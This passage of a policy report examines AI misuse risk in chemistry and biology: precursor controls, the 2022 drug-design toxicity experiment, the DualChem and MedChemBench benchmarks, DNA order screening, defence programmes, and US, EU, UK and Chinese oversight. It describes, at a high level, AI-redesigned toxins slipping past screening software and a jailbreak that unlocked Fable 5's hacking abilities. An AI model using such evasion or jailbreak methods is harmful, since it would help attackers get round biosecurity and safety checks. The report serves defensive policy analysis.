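Countries declare their work with these chemicals above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors.

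The European Union bars the public from buying certain explosives precursors above set concentrations and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. More than 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons precursors through the Australia Group.

These controls give a developer some protection beyond its own safeguards, because someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to obtain the materials. But lists work best against known substances, and making a new molecule might not require any listed ingredient. Some industrial chemicals are also too useful to restrict tightly, so safety depends on guarding the places that store them. Such protection can disappear quickly. In July 2023 the US Congress let the main federal programme for securing high-risk chemical sites lapse, and the government could no longer enforce the sites' security plans. A developer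 should check which controls are in force before relying on them to justify a wider release.

### The 2022 toxicity experiment

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* points out that concern about AI and chemical weapons is older than the current language models. The best-known demonstration of the risk was published in 2022 by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Urbina and Ekins worked at a small US company whose AI software for designing drugs normally avoided toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on how new science might affect weapons, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead.

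In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the toxicity score the researchers had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents that had not been in its training data, and many others were new molecules predicted to be more toxic than known agents. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. They recommended that developers offer such models through hosted access and share code and data only on request.

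The experiment showed that a tool built to avoid toxic molecules could be used to search for them with little extra work. It did not produce a weapon, or even show that the new molecules were as toxic as the software predicted. An attacker would still have to work out how to make a candidate, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it without being poisoned, keep it stable and deliver it. Most candidates would probably fail at one of these stages, as most candidate drugs do. Attackers also have little need for a new molecule, because known agents and industrial chemicals already work. The main attraction of a new one would be that it might not appear on any list of controlled chemicals.

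### What newer models and laboratories have added

Language models have since become much better at the chemistry itself. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench publicly on 20 November 2026. The test has 99 questions drawn from 117 papers and patents. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available points and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. (GPT-Rosalind-5.5's 27.5% in June may reflect different questions or marking.)

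One question asked for a molecule containing a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, building a ring of 15 atoms instead.

Astra scored 95.4% on assembling structures, but earned only about half the points for choosing between compounds or predicting their numerical properties. The 2022 list depended entirely on predicted properties, so today's best models are still weak at distinguishing real dangers from false leads. OpenAI cautioned that the results do not show whether a model can discover new drugs, and that the model may have seen some of the published answers.

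Automated laboratories now do some of the physical work. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots. The system planned two well-known reactions of a kind used to make drugs, wrote the code for the robots and obtained the expected products. People still had to move the sample plates.

Machines are still a long way from making any molecule on request, but an automated laboratory could eventually replace some of the skill that Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit. The laboratory's operator should know what each customer is making and check requests against more than a list of names. So should companies that make chemicals to order, which Urbina and colleagues considered poorly regulated.

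### DualChem

DualChem is a test of how language models handle chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and published it on 28 October 2026.

Reports call the centre both CAISI and CAISSI because its name has changed. It began as the AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current official name. The latest change probably follows the executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" in government use, which Dinner (2026) describes in *'We are getting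 a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

The government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions on topics such as molecular design, synthesis, purification and managing information. Evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed the questions. Scale keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes high scores more trustworthy but the questions harder for outsiders to judge.

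*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reported that the more than 30 models Scale tested had an average accuracy of about 50%, with the best at about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a language model and 48% with one. This gain is smaller than the fourfold improvement that biology novices showed in the on-screen trial, but the tasks and the people were different. The chemistry participants already had training, so the result is more relevant to a failed or disaffected chemist than to a complete beginner. The announcement gave neither the number of participants nor a margin of error.

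With a model's help, the chemists did about as well as the average model did alone, so they may not have made full use of the model, as may also have been true of the biology novices.

DualChem also examined whether models recognise risk. They often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway. This may be acceptable, since Scale chose questions with legitimate uses and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that Sehwag, who told FedScoop she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, found no such pattern. The models' ratings of each question's danger also agreed only weakly with the experts'.

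These results are a reason not to rely on the model's own refusals in chemistry. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) proposes a separate filter that screens the molecule and classifies the requested action separately. A doctor asking how to treat exposure to a nerve agent and someone asking how to make the agent may name the same substance, so a filter that checks only the name would treat them alike.

### What the OPCW has done on AI

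The OPCW has so far mainly studied AI and looked for ways to use it. Its scientific advisers heard briefings on machine learning and laboratory automation in 2024 (agenda in OPCW, 2024). The AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group, lists an expert meeting that April with IBM and Google DeepMind, and an AI research challenge. According to OPCW (2025), the organisation and Morocco held a global conference in Rabat that October on AI and the convention, where delegates discussed misuse and how to help developing countries benefit.

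A temporary working group of 15 experts began work on 1 January 2025, and its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March 2026. The questions it considered included what AI newly makes possible, which signs might reveal misuse, and how OPCW could use AI itself, according to a presentation by OPCW (2026). One of the working group's four subgroups covered prediction, synthesis and production.

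This work can inform a release, but the OPCW has no power to approve one. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require anyone to declare an AI model. Each member country must have a national authority that deals with the OPCW. A developer could ask that authority to confirm that an applicant's laboratory is genuine, or to suggest experts to review the developer's tests.

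### Which steps to keep and which to lighten

Most of the procedure carries over from biology. Published weights are just as hard to recall, stolen accounts are just as useful to attackers, and a developer still has to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The main differences are in how much to restrict and what to watch for.

| Step | Suggested approach in chemistry | Compared with biology |
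|---|---|---|
| Public tier | Answer most questions from the start, including ordinary drug design, and block help with making or using highly toxic agents | Lighter |
| Vetting | Require it only for detailed work on highly toxic substances, and accept existing licences or inspections as evidence | Lighter |
| Length of the restricted period | Weeks may be enough if tests find little uplift and material controls work | Usually shorter |
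| Model weights | Withhold them if a tool is unusually good at finding toxic molecules or ways to make them | Same |
| Monitoring | Look also for unexplained increases in quantity and attempts to avoid suppliers' checks | Different signals |
| Testing | Test chemical abilities separately, with chemists designing the tests | Needs more work |

Lighter rules would mostly help medicinal chemists. Even under Fable 5's narrower blocks, they face restrictions that make more sense for work on viruses.

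Toxins are harder to classify as biological or chemical. Living things make them, and someone might use a protein tool to redesign one, but they do not spread from person to person, so the chemical rules fit their worst case better. The tests should come from both fields.

### Where joint testing falls short

OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 a single rating for biology and chemistry, but the six risk tests described earlier were all about biology or biological laboratory work. The rating therefore provides little evidence about whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds for the two fields together, so a reader cannot easily tell which field led to a decision.

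Public question sets also cover chemistry less than biology. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used a common test of hazardous knowledge with 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. The margins of error were about twice as wide for chemistry. All four models scored 10 to 17 points lower in chemistry, so a biology score is a poor guide to a chemistry score.

Policy advice tends to combine the fields too. NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers chemical and biological misuse in one appendix and cyber misuse in another. When the US government asked in 2024 about the safety of chemical and biological models, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) made recommendations only on the biological ones. That is understandable for a group focused on pandemics, but other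 groups need to cover chemistry.

There is a good case for giving biology most of the funding because its worst case is much larger. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* accepts that difference but argues for separate tests, because a biologist may not think to ask about problems that matter in chemistry, such as the large difference between making a few milligrams of a substance and making it on an industrial scale. It also argues that questions about 500 dangerous chemicals would probably reveal little. Knowing that a compound is toxic is less worrying than being able to plan its synthesis, fix a failed reaction or increase production.

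*SciHazard* (2026) argues that several earlier tests, built from regulated substances or jailbreak prompts, measure factual recall more than realistic misuse. Its examples include ChemSafetyBench, which Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced to measure both accuracy and safety. DualChem is an improvement, but it is still a set of questions. Chemistry also needs laboratory trials with people, like those already run in biology.

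Amazon's results support the case for separate tests, because uplift differed between fields and general scores could not predict where it would appear. Chemists can now press for such tests by commenting on NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened for public comment on 24 November and closes on 22 February 2027.

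## Using the restricted period to build defences

Vetting and monitoring protect the public only until a comparable model is available without them. A developer that holds a model back should therefore use that time to make the model's later spread less dangerous. In biology, the main defences are DNA order screening, early detection of outbreaks, diagnostic tests, vaccines and treatments, and protective equipment.

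### How long each defence takes

Restricted periods have been short so far, lasting nine weeks for a Mythos-class model and 13 days for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-Rosalind is still restricted, but this gives little extra time to build defences because the public GPT-5.5 has most of the same knowledge. Anthropic's June estimate that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months is a reasonable planning assumption for language models, but openly released design tools have no restricted period.

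The table compares this with the time each defence needs. The times for detection, tests and equipment are rough estimates that assume money and staff are available from the start.

| Defence | Possible within about two months | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Better software at suppliers that already screen | The full US rule, in October 2027; most suppliers worldwide, perhaps by 2030 |
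| Outbreak detection | Faster analysis of samples that laboratories already collect | Regular sampling across a country, one to three years |
| Diagnostic tests | A test design, once scientists know the pathogen's genome | Enough tests for a whole country, several more months |
| Vaccines | Candidate designs and trial plans | A vaccine ready for authorisation, 100 days after a new threat appears at best |
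| New drugs | Candidate molecules | Approval by the normal route, 10 to 15 years |
| Protective equipment | Orders for existing masks and air filters | Full stockpiles, six months to two years |

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) set the 100-day target. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*, the 100 days run from identifying a threat to having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacturing. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months. Vaccine makers cannot finish a vaccine before the pathogen appears, but they can use a restricted period to prepare prototypes for related viruses and agree trial plans with regulators.

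Earlier detection makes every later step more effective. The Belfer Center notes that health authorities often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. It recommends monitoring wastewater and air, and using metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for one known pathogen. Suppose infections double every week. Over 100 days they would grow about 20,000-fold. If the authorities detected the outbreak and started work on a vaccine three weeks earlier, there would be only an eighth as many infections on the day it was ready.

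### How DNA screening works

A dangerous design does no harm until somebody makes it, and laboratories usually order the DNA from a commercial supplier. Screening these orders serves a similar purpose to the controls on chemical precursors. The supplier compares each order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If a sequence matches, staff ask what the DNA is for, and they can refuse the order or report it.

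*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) traces screening to the 2000s, when a customer bought a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting and scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common checks, but membership was voluntary.

Screening is fairly cheap, partly because free software exists. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. Such estimates depend on guesses about how many attacks screening would prevent, so this one is better evidence of modest costs than of the exact size of the benefits.

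In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and partner organisations published a study in *Science* that exposed a weakness in screening software, which looked mainly for similarity to known dangerous sequences. They used AI protein design tools to change the sequences of dangerous proteins while keeping the predicted structures much the same, then ran the new versions through the software. *Bioweapons*, a research summary, reports that the software missed more than 75% of the AI-designed toxins before it was updated and caught about 97% afterwards. The researchers worked with the software makers on the update before publishing. They did not make the redesigned proteins for the study, so they did not establish how many would have been harmful.

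The remaining 3% is less worrying if suppliers report suspicious orders, because someone who submitted one of these designs would have about a 97% chance of being flagged on the first attempt. But the 97% figure applies only to the kinds of design in the study and to suppliers that installed the update. On SecureBio's ABC-Bench, agents already beat the median expert at getting orders past screening, so software makers need to repeat this exercise for each new generation of models.

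An opinion piece in The Scientist, *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, argues that future software should judge what a sequence is likely to do, not just what it resembles. This would help with designs that have no close relative in nature.

Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept and says the mark does not degrade the protein's function. A supplier could use the mark to identify AI-designed orders and check them more closely. However, an attacker could choose a tool that adds no mark, so a supplier could not treat an unmarked order as safe.

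### Which countries require screening

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with software that NIST has checked. Benchtop machines that print DNA must not run any job the software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

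The policy arrived 15 months after the deadline President Trump set. It replaced a 2024 framework that would have introduced 50-nucleotide screening in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The new policy takes full effect about a year later, in October 2027. If Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months also holds for biology, other companies will have comparable models 4 to 10 months before then.

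Privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone, and they do an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reported specialists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, while many older ones remain in use, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA at all.

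Other countries have gone less far or are still debating a law.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy in force, with requirements phased in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must use certified suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, if the law passes |
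| New Zealand | Proposed law, stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers, if the law passes |
| China and India | No national policy | Nobody, though large Chinese suppliers say they screen |

No country in the table yet has a national law requiring every supplier to screen. The EU proposal would come closest, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, but Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported that health ministers held only a first debate on it in June. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that British ministers were considering legislation.

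A US law could protect people well beyond the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that rules for this market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers want to keep those customers. The November policy will reach fewer orders, since a supplier can ignore it and still sell to private buyers. Bills in both chambers of Congress would cover those sales too. The industry is unusually supportive. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

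Even with new laws, worldwide screening will take years. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

### What the three defence programmes have delivered

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026, six weeks after GPT-Rosalind. The programme gives selected teams free use of the model through its API to build defences. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups and small or medium-sized companies to apply, and OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive. Applicants must explain how they will prevent misuse, control access and share their results, and OpenAI gives preference to projects with a clear plan for sharing.

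The first partners were at different stages when the programme began. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how the model could help it choose and test possible treatments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to add it to a protein-engineering system, and OpenAI was extending access to CEPI for vaccine work, including for the Ebola outbreak at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* also named Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, which were using GPT-Rosalind for DNA screening. The screening work has the best chance of producing something useful within a short restricted period, because suppliers can install better software without waiting for a clinical trial.

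In June OpenAI published a wider plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It covers vaccines and treatments, early warning, diagnostics, respiratory protection and clean air, and rules out using the model for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens more harmful properties. The plan sets no dates or numerical targets, but OpenAI promises to measure results in a way that separates promising demonstrations from "validated progress". Publishing these measurements for the first partners would be a good start.

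Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced their bioresilience programme on 16 July. *Our approach to bioresilience* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups over the previous 12 months. Google DeepMind is giving trusted researchers access to its latest systems, and Isomorphic has set up a unit to design treatments during outbreaks. Google DeepMind also says its agent AlphaEvolve can make analysing metagenomic samples faster and cheaper, but gives no figure for the saving. At the time of the announcement, it was still exploring whether other models could help recognise new pathogens from their genomes.

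The largest commitment came from the UK government on 24 October. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent nonprofit that will first work on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Its support totals up to £300 million, of which £100 million is public money. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

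Credits cannot pay for wastewater sampling, laboratory staff or a vaccine trial, so the laboratory would have to cover most of its physical work from the government's third of the funding, unless it raises the philanthropic money ministers hope for. It will also depend on two companies whose models may add to the risks it studies. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee but had not named its members at the launch.

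All three programmes have so far delivered mainly access, partnerships and money. The launch announcements include no examples of an outbreak caught earlier with a programme's help, or of a vaccine or treatment reaching patients. Expecting either from programmes less than a year old would be unfair, but a developer cannot yet cite the programmes as evidence that wider access has become safer.

### Whether early access favours defenders

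Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start over attackers. The Economist's *From cyber-security to biosecurity* (2026) argued in May that biology may offer no such "defender's dividend", because nobody can fix the human body as quickly as software. If one engineered virus could kill billions of people, there would be no chance to learn from a first mistake. The magazine supported checks on DNA buyers but expected some buyers to get past them, because biological work uses ordinary materials that states cannot track the way they track nuclear materials. It recommended that governments restrict access to the models until researchers find better ways to remove their dangerous abilities.

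OpenAI expects these abilities to spread anyway, so it wants trusted partners to build the strongest defences "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". It also points out that natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents require much the same defences as attacks, so the work would be worthwhile even if no attack happened.

The two positions are closer than they sound. The Economist also wanted responsible researchers to use AI under security rules, and OpenAI accepts that progress in biology depends on laboratories, factories and public trust. They differ on how much a head start can improve safety, which varies from one defence to another.

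The Economist has the better argument on vaccines and drugs. AI can speed up design for both sides, but the defender then has to run safety trials, manufacture millions of doses and persuade people to take them. An attacker has to do none of this and also chooses the pathogen and when to release it.

DNA screening is the best counterexample. The Microsoft study worked much like Glasswing. Researchers used AI to find a flaw in screening software, and the software's makers fixed it before the details became public. Defenders benefit from this, but only where DNA suppliers screen orders.

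Masks, clean air and metagenomic sequencing can work against pathogens nobody has seen before, and a government can buy masks and ventilation without access to GPT-Rosalind. For these defences, the delay before wider release matters much more than early use of the model, but it helps only if somebody funds them during that time. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that there is still time to build layers of defence before AI-enabled weapons become more advanced. Stockpiles and sampling networks take so long to build that governments would have to start before a developer announces a dangerous model.

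Before it widens access, a developer can give screening companies early use of the model, ask them to test their software against its designs, and wait until the main suppliers have installed any fixes. That might take weeks or a few months, which fits the restricted periods companies have accepted so far. It would also make the next stage of the release depend on a tested defence. Vaccine projects deserve early access too, but a developer should not count on them to make a release safe within the year.

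## What governments have done so far

No federal law stops a US developer from widening access to a biology model before DNA suppliers have fixed their screening software. The November policy on DNA orders puts duties on federally funded laboratories and their suppliers, but not on the company that made the model. The federal government has mostly asked AI companies to share their models early and to police themselves. It has forced a released model offline once, in June 2026, using export-control powers.

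### The order Trump postponed and then signed

Some officials in the Trump administration had publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported.

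Tech Policy Press found that both the postponed May draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing. Earlier drafts had asked developers to give the government access 90 days before release, but the final order asked for 30 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). A source told Axios that David Sacks, who still advises Trump from outside the White House, had secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms while others pushed for mandatory reviews (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

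Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It lets a developer ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides with the help of classified tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government can then choose the trusted partners together.

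In a staged release, those 30 days come before the first stage, so officials would try the model before any vetted company or laboratory. But a developer can decline to take part, or can offer two days instead of 30. The order gives officials no power to extend the period or block the release.

On 29 May, between the postponement and the signing, OpenAI launched its biodefence programme after briefing the White House and several agencies, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026). Buntz observed that the company was setting its own terms for early government access a week after Washington had declined to set any.

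### The directive that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that ruled out licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier. He relied on export-control authority, which lets the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign nationals from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone, as *Five Things* described.

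The reported reason for the directive was a jailbreak, reportedly found by Amazon, that gave users access to Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic called the directive a "misunderstanding" and said the partner who found the jailbreak had used it only to identify a few minor, already known flaws.

Britain's AISI had already made more worrying progress against the same safeguards. It needed a few hours to get an answer to a single question about a cyberattack, and two days to extend the method to longer tasks carried out by an agent. The government took no known action over that result. Officials may have had unpublished evidence, but judging by the public record, they responded to the less serious problem.

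Biology does not seem to have played any part in the decision. In its launch documentation, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below its threshold for helping with new biological or chemical weapons, but described that judgement as "much less clear" than for any earlier model.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the directive "cartoonish government overreach". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that the government was using export law to regulate a model's content. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer worried about the precedent because a government that can switch off any model it considers dangerous gains a kind of editorial control that nobody voted for. *Five Things* expressed some sympathy for an emergency switch but unease about how the government had used this one.

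Their complaint is mainly about procedure, and it is fair. The government had not published any test that Fable 5 had failed or any standard for judging a jailbreak. Still, officials who believe a public model is dangerous need a way to act within days, and the voluntary order did not provide one.

Fable 5 was available again by 1 July, 19 days after the directive, with the new classifier described earlier. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations the government had approved.

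### The testing framework and the September accord

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it at the start of August. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on 3 August, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that the framework consisted of cybersecurity tests to measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced US models. The official she spoke to did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

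Companies saw a draft at the White House the next day, but Forlini (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

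The framework probably does not cover biology. The order behind it sets the threshold by "advanced cyber capabilities" alone and does not mention biology or chemistry. Its stated purpose for choosing trusted partners is secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, which would be an odd basis for selecting vaccine laboratories. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests in the same way as Reuters. A biology test cannot be ruled out without seeing the document, but there is no public sign of one.

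NIST's AI testing centre separately oversees an interagency group that examines models before release for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Leading US companies have agreed to submit models for these tests. The administration has not disclosed the agreements' details or what it would do if a model did badly.

deBlanc-Knowles, in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, warned that moving cyber tests out of the centre's remit could leave companies unsure which agency to work with. A general model such as Fable 5 raises both concerns at once. Its developer might deal with the NSA about hacking and with NIST's centre about biology, and only the NSA has the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

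Secrecy also makes the cyber process a poor model for biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It also notes that there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because a published biology test could tell an attacker what to ask for. That reason applies much less to the criteria for partners. A hospital laboratory that wants access needs to know what it has to prove, and it could learn this without seeing the test questions.

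On 29 September the White House did bring biology into an agreement with the industry. The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, including for biosecurity and chemical threats.
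- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The outside auditor could help in a staged release by checking whether the biology safeguards work before more people get access. But the accord creates no legal duty, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start", while Sacks treated it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. None of the four layers sets a condition for who may use a model or when access may widen, and the universities that build most design tools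 did not sign.

### The bills before Congress

A later president can cancel an executive order. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted calls for Congress to write lasting standards that cover chemical and biological abilities as well as cyber ones. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed more than a year ago would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI, and Hawley pressed for these reviews again when Trump signed the June order, according to Roll Call (2026).

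Three newer proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), go further. None had become law as of 4 December. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the government would use that power over a release.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a biology model it considered dangerous but would set no binding federal safety standards. A developer could therefore spend months preparing a release without knowing which test results would lead to a block. The advantage is flexibility, since scientists still disagree about which test scores matter in biology and a standard written today might be out of date by the time it took effect.

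Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. At present, they can release a model unless someone finds a way to stop them. The government could attach conditions to its approval, such as releasing the model to vetted laboratories first. How much the Act would slow medical progress depends on how quickly the regulator made decisions and whether release to vetted laboratories needed the same approval as a public launch.

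The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see a model's biological abilities develop during training, instead of getting a finished model shortly before launch. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a rule better suited to an agent that breaks into a company's network than to biology, where the likeliest harm comes from a person who deliberately follows a model's advice.

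Timing is a particular problem for the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within a year, by June 2027.

All three proposals are about frontier AI, so an ordinary protein design tool from a university would probably fall outside them. A power to block a model also has to be used before the developer publishes the weights.

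### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it and Meta has refused, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other risks. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may put a model on the market only if it judges the risk to be within that limit. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its safeguards. The Code lists staged release as one possible safeguard. A developer can limit an API to vetted users, widen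 access as monitoring results come in, and hold back the weights at first.

In the EU, the developer makes the first decision about releasing its model, and the European Commission checks the reasoning. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and fine a provider. It can also require the provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the training company Enterprise DNA (2026) noted. It is too early to know how the Commission would use them against a biology model.

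GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October, found that the rules leave developers a lot of discretion. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare their biological tests. The Office also knows little about what companies do when a worrying result appears after launch.

GovAI also found that developers' evaluations have largely concentrated on the standard version of a model. Trusted access programmes, which provide the version with the fewest safeguards, have received less consistent attention. From a report on GPT-5.5, a regulator would learn how well the public model refuses dangerous requests, but little about what an insider or a thief could get from GPT-Rosalind.

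The imbalance is understandable because far fewer people can use the restricted version and the developer has checked them. Those limits affect how many attackers will reach the model, but the regulator also needs to know how much each of them could do with it. GovAI puts evaluating trusted access first among its five priorities. It also wants developers to link each capability threshold to a named response, which would make it harder for a company to reach a threshold and then decide that nothing needs to change.

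Most protein and genome tools fall outside these duties because they are not general-purpose models. A company might therefore have to give the AI Office a detailed report on a language model but nothing comparable on the specialist tool that its agent uses.

### Britain, China and the US states

Britain has funded defences through its AI Biosecurity Lab, but its influence on releases comes mainly from AISI. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot hold back a release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 even though AISI had made progress towards a jailbreak, but the company disclosed that result, which helped users judge its claims about the safeguards.

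Since August 2023, China has required companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can therefore delay a public service or keep it off the market. The rules mainly address illegal and politically sensitive content, so passing the assessment is weak evidence that a model is safe in biology. They also exempt models that an organisation develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A research institute could use a powerful biology model internally without assessment or registration, and a company that publishes weights for foreigners to download is not clearly offering a service in China.

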